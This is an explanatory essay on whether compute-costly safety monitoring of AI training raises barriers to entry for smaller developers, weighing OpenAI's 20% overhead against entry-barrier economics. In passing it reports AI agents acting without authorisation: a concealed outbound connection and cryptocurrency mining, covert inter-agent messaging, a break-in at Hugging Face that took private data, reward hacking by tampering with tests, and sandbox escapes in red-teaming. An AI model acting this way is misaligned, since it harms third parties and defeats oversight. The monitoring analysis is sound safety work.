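# Compute-Costly Safety Monitoring and Barriers to Entry for Smaller AI Developers

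## Background: training runs, monitoring and barriers to entry

Safety monitoring is the use of automated systems to watch a model during training and testing and alert staff when it does something dangerous. Monitors use computing power that the developer could otherwise spend on building models. In August 2026, OpenAI made monitoring a requirement for much of its own training and testing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitors use roughly 20% as much compute as the activity they watch. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argued that extra cost on that scale would "heighten the barrier to entry for building frontier-grade foundational models".

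Whether compute-heavy safety monitoring would create a barrier to entry for smaller AI developers is partly an engineering question and partly an economic one, and economists have disagreed for decades about what a barrier to entry is.

### How a model comes to act during training

Developers call computing power "compute", and use the word for both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Building a model starts with pretraining, in which the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February survey of the field. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

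During pretraining, the model only learns from examples. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Attempting a task requires running the model, which engineers call inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "inference" only for running a model after training. OpenAI's 20% figure is based on a broader definition that also includes running a model during training and when staff test it.

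*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, describes training a model on coding tasks. In each task, the model receives a real software bug. It edits files and runs code, reading the output of each command before typing the next, until it submits a fix. The software's own tests then determine the reward. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, which in this case had no internet connection. Even with a training set of only about 280 tasks, the team concluded that it needed to filter commands, because an unrestricted model will try dangerous ones and may earn the reward by sabotaging the tests.

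The largest developers do the same thing on a far greater scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a sandbox system that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built and has used for RL training and testing across several generations of models.

A model that can run code can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an early case from the training of ROME, an AI agent (a model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools). During reinforcement learning, ROME opened a concealed connection from a machine in Alibaba's cloud to an outside address. The team also found it using training chips to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had authorised either action. The first sign of trouble came from ordinary security alerts.

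A larger case changed OpenAI's practice. In May and June 2026 the company began RL training on several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents were not allowed to communicate with one another or reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they did both by leaving messages in a service that stored software packages and by exploiting flaws in it. In July, during tests of hacking skill, agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took full control of one server and obtained some private data.

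OpenAI already had monitors, but they did not run on those tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have performed, because OpenAI had by then improved its techniques using what it learned from the incident. Another, less dramatic episode offers some support for monitoring that appears independent. In July, OpenAI described how monitored internal use of another model, which works alone for very long periods, had exposed unwanted behaviour that its existing tests missed. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and then restored it.

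Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

### What monitors do, and what they are not

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Activation classifiers, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity, check every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model produces. When a classifier flags something, the system passes the case to automated investigators that use much more compute. These examine the model's actions, any available written reasoning and the whole sequence of events, looking for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless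 they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The August 2026 requirement applied to RL training and testing with tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it applied whenever the model ran with tools. By late September, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, was saying that the company monitored all training runs, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an interview in MIT Technology Review.

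Monitored inference is any inference that the monitors check. Monitoring overhead is the compute the monitors use, as a percentage of the compute used for monitored inference. An overhead of 20 percent may be a much smaller share of a developer's total compute, which also includes work outside the August requirement, such as pretraining.

Other developers check their training runs by simpler means. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) removes leaked solutions from tasks in advance, blocks forbidden actions as they occur and audits the records afterwards. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a free tool for RL training, includes a system that records each attempt for later inspection. Both teams were worried that models would cheat and so learn the wrong behavior. Some monitoring is therefore worth doing for the developer's own benefit, because even a developer that cared nothing for public safety would want to know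 whether its model was cheating to earn rewards.

Monitoring training and internal use is different from filtering customers' misuse. A filter in a finished product blocks harmful requests or answers, so its cost rises with the number of customers. A company can have excellent filters and still not monitor its own training runs or internal use. OpenAI had not applied its customer-facing safeguards to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

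Paperwork such as safety reports, published policies and incident reports takes time from staff and lawyers but needs hardly any compute. A law may require a lot of it without requiring anyone to run a monitor. The argument about compute and competition applies only to the monitoring of a developer's own training, testing and internal use.

### Who competes

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their access to compute is hard to match. For example, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, AMD and Oracle among OpenAI's suppliers.

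The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. They are known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A firm that builds its own sandbox infrastructure for successive generations of models has already entered the market, so these companies should not be classed as small just because they are not American.

"Small developer" can mean either a well-funded challenger or a small research group. A well-funded challenger is a new company with enough capital to attempt a frontier model but little revenue and few safety staff. A small research group, in a university or a start-up, usually adapts a model that someone else has trained. One cheap method is distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done this with as few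 as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, it cannot directly advance the frontier.

The challenger is closest to the entrant in economic theory, a firm deciding whether to invest in a market. A research group adapting a modest model would not come near the capability at which OpenAI's own requirement begins. That could change, because OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. A group could then start from a powerful model that it had not paid to train.

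Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that they cannot split a project to stay below a legal limit. Under this definition, a start-up that builds a model jointly with a very large company does not count as a small developer.

### What economists mean by a barrier to entry

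Joe Bain published the first thorough study of entry barriers in 1956. He defined a barrier as an advantage that lets established sellers keep prices above the competitive level, and so earn above-normal profits, without attracting new firms. In 1968 George Stigler proposed a narrower definition, under which a barrier is a cost that entrants must bear but established firms do not. Most later writers take this to mean that the established firms must never have borne the cost in the past either.

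The two definitions differ on costs that every firm pays. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, shows this with a simple model. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where Q is the quantity sold and P is the price. Serving one more customer costs nothing, and a firm's only expense is a sunk cost, a sum it pays to enter and can never recover. Before subtracting that cost, a lone seller earns 1/4. If N new firms join it, each firm earns 1/(N+2)², or 1/9 with one newcomer.

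A toll bridge fits the model well, because a bridge costs a lot to build and an extra crossing costs almost nothing. Suppose a single bridge would earn $225 million over its life, and two competing bridges would earn $100 million each. (These figures are the formula's results multiplied by $900 million.) If a bridge costs $90 million, a second company will build one and make a profit of $10 million. If a safety rule then adds $20 million to the cost of every bridge, including the one already standing, the second company would lose $10 million, so it doesn't build. The first company still has the only bridge and makes a profit of $115 million. This is a barrier to entry under Bain's definition but not under Stigler's, since both companies face the same $110 million cost.

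The certificate-of-need laws of some American states, which the U.S. Delegation to the OECD's *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005) describes, are a barrier in Stigler's sense. A new health care provider must persuade the state that the area needs its services, often over the objections of existing providers, while a hospital that opened before the law did not have to.

Some obstacles to entry meet neither definition. OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006) repeats an example from the economist Harold Demsetz, in which a city issues a limited number of taxi licences and sells them at the market price. The licence is not a barrier under Stigler's definition, because old and new drivers pay the same price. It is not a barrier under Bain's either, because that price offsets any extra profit. The limit still leaves the city with fewer taxis than it would otherwise have.

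In 2004, Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams tried to clarify the dispute by distinguishing economic barriers from antitrust barriers. An economic barrier, following Stigler, is a cost that entrants must incur but incumbents do not or did not. An antitrust barrier is a cost that delays entry and leaves society worse off than if equally costly entry had happened immediately. The need for a factory that takes three years to build is an antitrust barrier, because customers may pay high prices during the delay. It is not an economic barrier, because the established firm also had to wait for its factory. According to the OECD, many competition agencies treat two years as the longest acceptable wait for entry.

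In *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, McAfee and Mialon (2004) distinguish primary barriers, which deter entry on their own, from ancillary barriers, which only reinforce other barriers. Economies of scale, meaning costs per unit that fall as output grows, are an example of an ancillary barrier because they deter a newcomer only if customers are also slow to switch. Several ancillary barriers can add up to a primary one, so a cost that looks harmless by itself may still matter in a market that is already hard to enter.

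Two other points about barriers to entry are relevant to monitoring. First, a rule that applies to every firm can still burden some more than others. Some American states have proposed that only lawyers may supervise the completion of house sales, and the U.S. Delegation to the OECD observes that such rules cover old and new firms alike but shut out cheaper providers who do no other legal work. Second, a barrier is not necessarily bad. The OECD notes that safety rules make it harder to enter the nuclear waste hauling business, but few people would want to abolish them all.

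### The argument in five premises

The claim that monitoring keeps smaller developers out depends on several premises, and their importance varies with the definition of a barrier to entry. Under Stigler's definition, the claim depends almost entirely on the second premise below. Under Bain's, an equal cost may be enough, as with the bridges, if it is large enough to make an otherwise profitable entry lose money.

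1. Monitoring takes much compute. This depends on the overhead and also on how much of a developer's total compute the monitors watch.

2. The cost weighs more on small developers than on large ones. A fixed cost, which stays the same however much compute a developer uses, would do so. A proportional cost, which rises in step with compute, takes the same share from everyone, though a company short of money may find that share harder to spare.

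3. Small developers would be covered. If a law exempts them, or if only the largest companies monitor by choice, the direct cost falls on the incumbents.

4. The cost is large beside the other costs of entry. A challenger must in any case pay for chips, data and skilled staff, and monitoring has to make a difference on top of those.

5. Developers cannot cheaply reduce the cost. If a small developer can borrow or buy a good monitor, or get most of the protection from a light one, today's overhead is a poor guide to what later entrants will pay.

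## How much compute monitoring takes

The claim that monitoring takes a lot of compute rests mostly on one figure, the 20% overhead that OpenAI reported on August 18, 2026. The overhead's share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much of the company's work the monitors cover.

### Why OpenAI widened its monitoring

Before August 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use and RL training of its most advanced models. Both can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. OpenAI did not monitor some other training and testing that involved tools, including the tests of hacking skill during which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

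OpenAI gave a further reason for the change on August 7, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, which it had not yet released. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model is also critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including Sol, one level lower. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

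OpenAI responded immediately by monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. On August 18 it announced the wider requirement, which also covers models of Sol's capability. The 20% is the total compute used to run the monitors, relative to the compute used by the work being monitored. It isn't the increase caused by the new policy, because OpenAI was already monitoring part of this work.

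### What the 20% pays for

OpenAI's activation classifiers can take little compute even though they run all the time, because they use numbers the model has already computed and don't need another model to process the text. The automated investigators run only on flagged activity, but each case takes far more compute. OpenAI's 30-minute target for alerts also affects the cost, since the investigations cannot wait for idle chips. The most serious alerts also take up the time of the safety, security and research teams.

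OpenAI had promised more detail, and on October 29 it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). By then the system had four automated layers: activation probes (also called activation classifiers), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Human staff then respond. The company also tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits its current internal traffic for things they missed. The 20% estimate is from August, so it may not apply to the October system.

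A simple formula shows why the cost of a layered system can vary so much. Call the overhead h. Then

h = a + f × r

where a is the cost of the checks that run all the time, f is the share of activity that those checks pass on, and r is the compute needed to investigate a piece of activity divided by the compute that produced it. Suppose the constant checks add 1% and an investigation takes ten times as much compute as the activity under investigation. (Both numbers are invented.) The overhead reaches 20% when the checks pass on 1.9% of activity, because 0.01 + 0.019 × 10 = 0.20. If better classifiers passed on half as much, the overhead would drop to 10.5%.

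OpenAI says that the overhead varies substantially across training and testing workloads, as expected from the formula. A monitor has much more to investigate when a model is practising break-ins than when it is practising arithmetic, because many of the model's actions look suspicious and the monitor has to separate the break-ins that belong to the exercise from those that don't. The overhead could therefore be well above 20% for a developer whose work leans towards hacking or long tasks with many tools, and much lower for one that trains a model mainly on mathematics.

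IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Anthropic's published figures on how often its own monitors raise a flag. One monitor checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. In August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another reviews finished work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Overall, Anthropic's systems flag between one and two of every thousand agent activities for further review.

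At that rate, investigations that use ten times as much compute as the activity would add only 1% or 2% to the overhead. If OpenAI's monitors flagged activity just as rarely, most of its 20% would have to come from the constant checks, or from investigations that use far more compute than the example assumes. Flags are probably more common at OpenAI, though, because its monitors watch models in the middle of training, while Anthropic's figures are for agents at work on its systems. Models in the middle of training may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI points out in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

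### From monitored inference to all compute

The August requirement left out pretraining, models weaker than Sol, and any training or testing in which the model has no tools.

To turn the overhead into a share of all compute, suppose that a developer used 100 units of compute before it had any monitors, and that a share s of this was the inference it now wants to monitor. The monitors need h units for every unit they watch, so they add 100 × h × s units. The total rises to 100 × (1 + hs), and the monitors' share of the new total is

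hs / (1 + hs)

If monitoring has an overhead of 20% and covers half of all compute, hs is 0.1, and the monitors use 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, of the total including monitoring. The table gives the result for other values.

| Share of compute monitored (s) | Overhead of 5% | Overhead of 20% | Overhead of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 10.7% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 4.8% | 16.7% | 28.6% |

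Only the 20% overhead comes from OpenAI. The other two overheads and the values of s are illustrative. OpenAI did not say in August what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The bottom row cannot describe OpenAI in August, because the company also used compute for pretraining and serving customers, which the requirement did not cover.

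Even an RL training run uses only part of its compute for inference, because it also has to adjust the model's parameters after each round of attempts. If the attempts took 70% of the run's compute (again, an invented figure), a 20% overhead on them would increase the run's total compute by 14%.

The formula assumes that the developer buys extra chips for its monitors. A developer that cannot get more chips has to cut back on other work to run them. If the monitors' compute comes entirely out of the monitored work, the developer can do only 1/(1 + h) as much of that work as before. At an overhead of 20%, that is a sixth less, whatever the value of s. A training run made up only of inference would take twelve weeks instead of ten on the same chips.

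A company's decision to enter a market can depend on whether monitoring overhead applies to all of its compute or only part of it. In the toll bridge example, a second bridge costs $90 million to build and would earn $100 million. If the building cost were all compute and 30% of it were monitored, a 20% overhead on the monitored part would add $5.4 million, leaving the second company a profit of $4.6 million. If half were monitored, the overhead would add $9 million and the profit would shrink to $1 million. If all of it were monitored, the overhead would add $18 million, and the company would stay out because it would lose $8 million.

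The first premise therefore holds, but more weakly than it would if total costs rose by 20%. A 20% overhead raises a developer's total costs by 20% only if the developer spends all its money on compute and monitors all of it. Spending on salaries, data and unmonitored compute makes the increase smaller. eWeek had a 20% cost in mind when it warned of a higher barrier to entry, but total costs for the work covered in August must have risen by less. The exact increase depends on s, which only the developer knows.

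The share has probably grown since then. OpenAI's chief research officer said that by late September the company monitored all training runs. The company also decided to monitor released models of Astra's class for unauthorised actions, using classifiers similar to its internal ones. In August, an OpenAI spokesperson had said that the monitoring cost came from internal research and that the company would not pass it on to customers. Monitoring customers' use of Astra adds a new cost that grows with sales. It also makes monitoring a developer's own work harder to distinguish from filtering a finished product, since similar classifiers now do both.

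### Anthropic's figure of 6%

One apparent check is Anthropic's figure for safety work, which took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 17, 2026) proposes that developers report how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide up their compute. The company chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

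The 6% is close to the 5.7% in the table, but that is a coincidence. Anthropic's figure covers safety work in general, while OpenAI's estimate covers only monitors. Anthropic's is also a percentage of all the compute it uses for AI research and development, while OpenAI's is a percentage of only the inference that its monitors watch. A single company could report both kinds of figure without contradiction. Suppose it used 1,000 units of compute for research and development, including 60 for safety work, and monitored 200 units of inference. With an overhead of 20%, its monitors would use 40 units, which the company might count as part of the 60 or as part of the compute used to run its agents.

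Anthropic also warned against reading the 6% as a measure of effort. Safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a company could hire many safety researchers and still report a small percentage. Monitoring is different because the compute it needs rises with the amount of activity monitored. The figure also covers a single week in July, before OpenAI widened its monitoring and before the debate about slowing AI development. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

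*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal by researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also contains percentages that could cause confusion. They come from a sample disclosure for an imaginary company, which Dean and Larsen invented to show what such a disclosure might look like. The company uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable, 21% to serve customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers that look for misuse, and 4% for other research. The remaining 7% is unused because some chips are always idle. Dividing the 4% for classifiers by the 21% for customers gives an overhead of 19%. This is very near OpenAI's estimate but isn't evidence for it, because the figures are invented.

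The more useful part of their proposal is a log of every job that runs on a developer's chips, in which each monitoring job carries a pointer to the work it monitors. Anyone with access to the log could add up the compute used by monitors and the compute they monitored, and so calculate h and s. Two developers with the same overhead may be monitoring very different shares of their work, and outsiders currently cannot see this difference. Dean and Larsen want the log mainly to check whether developers are keeping to an agreed slowdown, but regulators could also use it to enforce rules on how developers divide their compute.

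### Costs outside the 20%

Besides monitoring its models, OpenAI halted some of its work in response to the summer's events. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided one workload at a time what could safely resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned RL run was paused for longer and restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

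Most of the engineering work went into isolation. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any workload that executes model-written code. It has added network controls meant to keep an agent that breaks out of one workload from reaching the internet. It also removed shared services that might contain flaws of the kind its agents had exploited before the break-in, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems. Work on Astra and on models built for hacking has to meet the strictest version of these rules. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads had not yet moved to the new environments, and those for safety and alignment research were due to move first.

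Some of this security work takes a lot of compute too. In October, OpenAI described building offline environments for training and then having its strongest models try to break out of them, which it called "high-compute red-teaming". The agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, to reach the internet by new routes and to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's August estimate does not cover this red-teaming, which is separate from monitoring.

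The monitoring overhead uses more compute than the pause wasted. Over a year, a 20% overhead uses as much compute as about ten weeks of the monitored work (0.2 × 52 = 10.4). A two-week pause wastes at most two weeks' worth, and less if the developer can use the chips for something else. But a pause also delays the model, and a competitor may release first. OpenAI wrote that its monitors need "meaningful compute", and that the new security standards for its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify the delays. This wording suggests that the 20% overhead was not the most burdensome part of the change.

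Anthropic continued without a pause, arguing in August that its own safeguards were good enough and citing a 186-page risk report as evidence. OpenAI had to stop partly because it was rebuilding its environments while models were training in them. A new company that built strong isolation from the start could avoid that kind of interruption. It would still have to pay engineers to design the isolation, and the second premise is about largely fixed costs like this one.

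### Whether the overhead will fall or rise

There are good reasons to expect monitors that use less compute. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, described one approach in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means earning a reward in training without doing what the task intended, such as by tampering with the tests that grade the work. Goodfire found a clear signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes that detect it in real time. A developer that can catch this behaviour with a probe does not need a second model to read every attempt. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, and reward hacking is only one of the things a monitor must look for. It is an important one, though, because in Goodfire's account of the Hugging Face break-in, the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on a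 test.

Anthropic reported that the misuse classifiers it uses to filter customers' traffic needed about 24% extra compute in 2025 and only about 1% in 2026. If monitors of training followed the same path, an overhead of 20% would shrink to less than 1%, and the first premise would fail. But monitoring training is harder than filtering traffic, because a monitor may have to infer the purpose of a long series of actions that are each harmless alone. OpenAI's system also already runs a low-compute detector first, so it cannot save compute again by adding one.

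Better-behaved models would also reduce the compute needed, because investigators would have less to do. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face incident, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI wants future models to be so well aligned that they never set off the monitors. In the formula, f would then fall towards zero, leaving only the constant checks. It is uncertain how far a developer could then cut back on monitoring, because finding nothing could mean that the model is safe or that the monitor is missing something.

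Astra also needs far fewer tokens than Sol to develop working attacks, so monitoring a given task takes less compute. This does not lower the overhead, which is the ratio of monitoring compute to the compute used to run the model, because both amounts fall.

However, OpenAI researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable. Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on the researchers' study of what makes this reasoning more or less useful to a monitor. They could not measure usefulness directly, so they used two stand-ins, which they call imperfect: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its written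 reasoning looks like. Models that were better at predicting text before RL training were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. RL training, and training on text produced by other models, could increase control over the reasoning.

The study is about how well monitoring works, and its implications for compute use are less certain. A developer whose monitors get less information from written reasoning could have its investigators examine more activity in more detail, which would raise f and r. It could also rely more on activation classifiers, which do not need written reasoning and take little compute. Or it could keep using the same amount of compute and catch less. The overhead would rise only in the first case, so a stable overhead would not prove that monitoring has stayed as effective.

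Changes in coverage may affect the share of compute that monitoring takes more than changes in overhead do. Suppose a developer monitors 30% of its compute at an overhead of 20%, so that the monitors take 5.7% of the new total. If it then halved the overhead to 10% but extended monitoring to all its work, the monitors' share would rise to 9.1%. OpenAI widened its coverage twice between early August and early September of 2026, and a company has more reason to monitor everything when its monitors are better and use less compute.

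## Whether monitoring costs weigh more on small developers

A 20% overhead on monitored inference raises the cost of that inference by the same percentage for a small developer as for a large one, so the cost of running monitors weighs equally on developers that do the same mix of work. But a developer must also build and test its monitors, isolate the systems in which its models run, and have people ready to answer alerts. These costs depend much less on how much compute the developer uses, so they take a larger share of a small budget.

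Critics of regulation often point to fixed costs. Marar (2026) argued in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* that differing state privacy laws hit small technology firms hardest because they "lack the scale to spread fixed regulatory costs". Frazier warned in *From Paralysis to Progress* that state audit and reporting rules could lead AI start-ups to abandon projects, move elsewhere or sell themselves to larger companies. Neither measured the effect on AI developers. Both were writing about legal procedure, so their argument applies to the fixed costs of monitoring and has little bearing on its other costs.

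### Proportional and fixed costs

The compute that runs the monitors is a proportional cost, because twice as much monitored inference needs about twice as much monitoring.

Building the detectors is closer to a fixed cost. The developer has to collect examples of dangerous behaviour, train a classifier to recognise them, and test it against recorded incidents and simulated attacks. That takes about as much work for a model that will produce a billion tokens as for one that will produce a trillion. But the cost rises with the number of models, because a classifier trained on one model's internal activity will usually need retraining for the next.

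The cost of isolation is only partly fixed. A developer designs its sandboxes and network controls once, whatever the size of its training runs, but then has to move each kind of workload into the new environment. A well-funded challenger with three kinds of workload would have far fewer to move than OpenAI. Its fixed cost would also be lower, but probably by a smaller proportion than its compute budget.

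Even the running cost can weigh proportionally more on small developers. Alerts come at irregular times and OpenAI wants them investigated quickly, so a developer needs spare servers for busy periods. A common rule of thumb for queues sets the spare capacity at about twice the square root of the average load. A developer whose investigations keep 4 servers busy on average therefore needs 4 more, which doubles the cost, while one whose investigations keep 400 busy needs 40 more, which adds only 10%. A small developer can avoid most of this extra cost by renting servers by the hour or by borrowing some from its training run during an investigation.

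Differences in how developers use their compute may matter more. A small research group that adapts an open-weight model does no pretraining and may have no customers, so RL training and testing use nearly all its compute. If 70% of that compute were monitored inference, a 20% overhead would add 14% to the group's compute bill. A large developer that also pretrains models and serves the public might monitor only 30% of its compute, which would add 6%. Both shares are hypothetical. The group would need such monitoring only if its model were capable enough to be dangerous, and few adapted open-weight models have been.

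### The burden on budgets of different sizes

Let B be a developer's yearly compute budget before it has any monitors, and F the yearly fixed cost of monitoring. As before, h is the overhead on monitored inference and s is the share of compute that the developer monitors. The cost of monitoring, as a fraction of the compute budget, is then

hs + F/B

The first term is the same for every developer with the same h and s. The second grows as the budget shrinks. With an overhead of 20% and half of all compute monitored, the first term is 10%. (The earlier figure of 9.1% for the same case was a share of the new total, which includes the monitors.)

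The fixed cost, F, is the least certain number here. The assumed $20 million would pay for 33 people at $500,000 a year each, plus $3.5 million of compute for testing. The table shows the burden at that figure and at a lower and a higher one.

| Yearly fixed cost (F) | Budget of $10 billion | Budget of $1 billion | Budget of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 10.05% | 10.5% | 15% |
| $20 million | 10.2% | 12% | 30% |
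| $100 million | 11% | 20% | 110% |

If the fixed cost of monitoring is $20 million, a well-funded challenger with a $1 billion budget spends that plus $100 million on running monitors. The share of its budget that goes to monitoring is less than two percentage points higher than that of a company ten times its size. A start-up with a $100 million budget spends about three times the percentage that the largest company does. The fixed cost exceeds the proportional cost when the budget is below F/(hs), which is $200 million here. If the fixed cost were $100 million, that threshold would be $1 billion, and the fixed cost would be a significant burden for the challenger too.

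For a small research group with $5 million of compute, a fixed cost of $20 million gives a burden of 410%. Such a group would not build the system, but would use simpler checks, borrow someone else's tools or avoid work that requires monitoring.

If two developers have the same overhead and coverage, hs is the same for both, so the gap between their burdens depends only on the fixed cost and their budgets. If the overhead fell from 20% to 1%, the burden would drop from 10.2% to 0.7% for the $10 billion company and from 30% to 20.5% for the $100 million start-up. The gap would still be 19.8 percentage points, but the start-up's burden would be about 29 times the larger company's instead of about three times. Monitors that use less compute therefore weaken the first premise, that monitoring takes much compute, but make the remaining burden more uneven in relative terms.

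Developers pay some fixed costs up front. If a developer spends $80 million on detectors and isolation that last four years, the cost enters the formula as $20 million a year. But a challenger that fails after one year has still spent the whole $80 million, and can recover little of it by selling software it wrote for its own systems.

### Staff who answer the alerts

OpenAI's safety, security and research teams must each be able to respond to a serious alert within 30 minutes, and training runs continue through nights and weekends. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 168/40 = 4.2 people working 40 hours each. One post on each of the three teams takes 12.6 people in total, or about 13, before allowing for leave. If each person works 46 weeks of the year, the total rises to between 14 and 15.

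At $500,000 each, 13 people cost $6.5 million a year. That is 0.065% of a $10 billion compute budget, 0.65% of a $1 billion budget and 6.5% of a $100 million budget.

These numbers are for having someone at a desk at all times. Staff with other daytime jobs can instead take turns being on call at night with pagers, which costs less but tires them out quickly if alarms are frequent. A start-up could also give all three roles to one person at a time and manage with 4.2 people, but the same person would then be responsible both for finishing the training run and for stopping it.

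A small developer can also let the system pause a run automatically if an alarm goes off when nobody is on duty. One false alarm a week that stops a run for ten hours wastes 10/168, or 6%, of its running time. The loss is about $6 million a year for a run that uses $100 million of compute a year, nearly as much as the 13 people would cost, and about $600,000 for a run that uses $10 million. Automatic pauses therefore replace a fixed cost with one that is roughly proportional to compute spending, which suits small developers best. They work badly if the monitors raise many false alarms.

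OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. If models also took over the first response to alerts, some spending on staff would become spending on compute, and the cost would depend more on how much the developer trains. A small developer would benefit only if it had access to a model good enough for the job.

### Whether the cost is a barrier to entry

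Under Stigler's definition, an overhead that every developer pays at the same rate is not a barrier to entry. Neither is a fixed cost of $20 million that established developers have also paid, even if it takes 20% of one company's compute budget and 0.2% of another's. McAfee and Mialon note that economies of scale and large capital requirements are not barriers under this definition when newcomers and incumbents have equal access to technology. A cost that takes a larger share of small developers' budgets is therefore a barrier only if established firms have not had to pay it.

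Bain's definition leads to a different calculation. In Schmalensee's model of sunk costs, the number of firms that enter depends only on what each newcomer must spend, not on what the incumbent spent, because the incumbent's money is gone whether or not anyone enters. Under the assumptions above, monitoring adds $120 million to the cost of entry for a well-funded challenger that needs $1 billion of compute to match the frontier: $100 million to run the monitors and $20 million in fixed costs. The proportional cost of running the monitors discourages entry five times as much as the fixed costs, even though every competitor pays it at the same rate.

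Most of this challenger's problem comes from overhead that grows with compute, rather than from the fixed costs that people usually complain about. It cannot enter with a small budget and a proportionally small overhead, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute would not compete at the frontier. It has to buy as much compute as a frontier model needs and pay the overhead on all the compute that is monitored.

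The argument is weaker where a company can succeed on a small scale. Schmalensee also describes a market of many small firms, in which each must spend money it can't recover before it learns how efficiently it can produce. A larger sunk cost discourages entry and raises prices. But if all the established firms merged and tried to raise prices further, newcomers would enter and push them back down. Schmalensee concludes that sunk costs alone, without economies of scale, create no antitrust barrier. Businesses that adapt open-weight models for particular trades may operate in a similar market. If so, monitoring would make their services more expensive without protecting established firms from new competitors.

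A monitoring rule may also delay entry before it takes effect. McAfee and Mialon point out that sunk costs and uncertainty reinforce each other, because a firm that invests gives up the option to wait for better information. Suppose a challenger can spend $1 billion on a model that will earn $1.12 billion, with an even chance that a new rule will add $200 million to its costs. If it invests now, it either makes $120 million or loses $80 million, for an average profit of $20 million. If it waits and invests only if the rule is not adopted, it makes $120 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $60 million. So it waits, even though investing now would be profitable on average. This example leaves out whatever the challenger would lose to competitors in the meantime. McAfee and Mialon class this kind of delay, which lasts only as long as the uncertainty, as an antitrust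 barrier.

### When an entrant pays more than an incumbent

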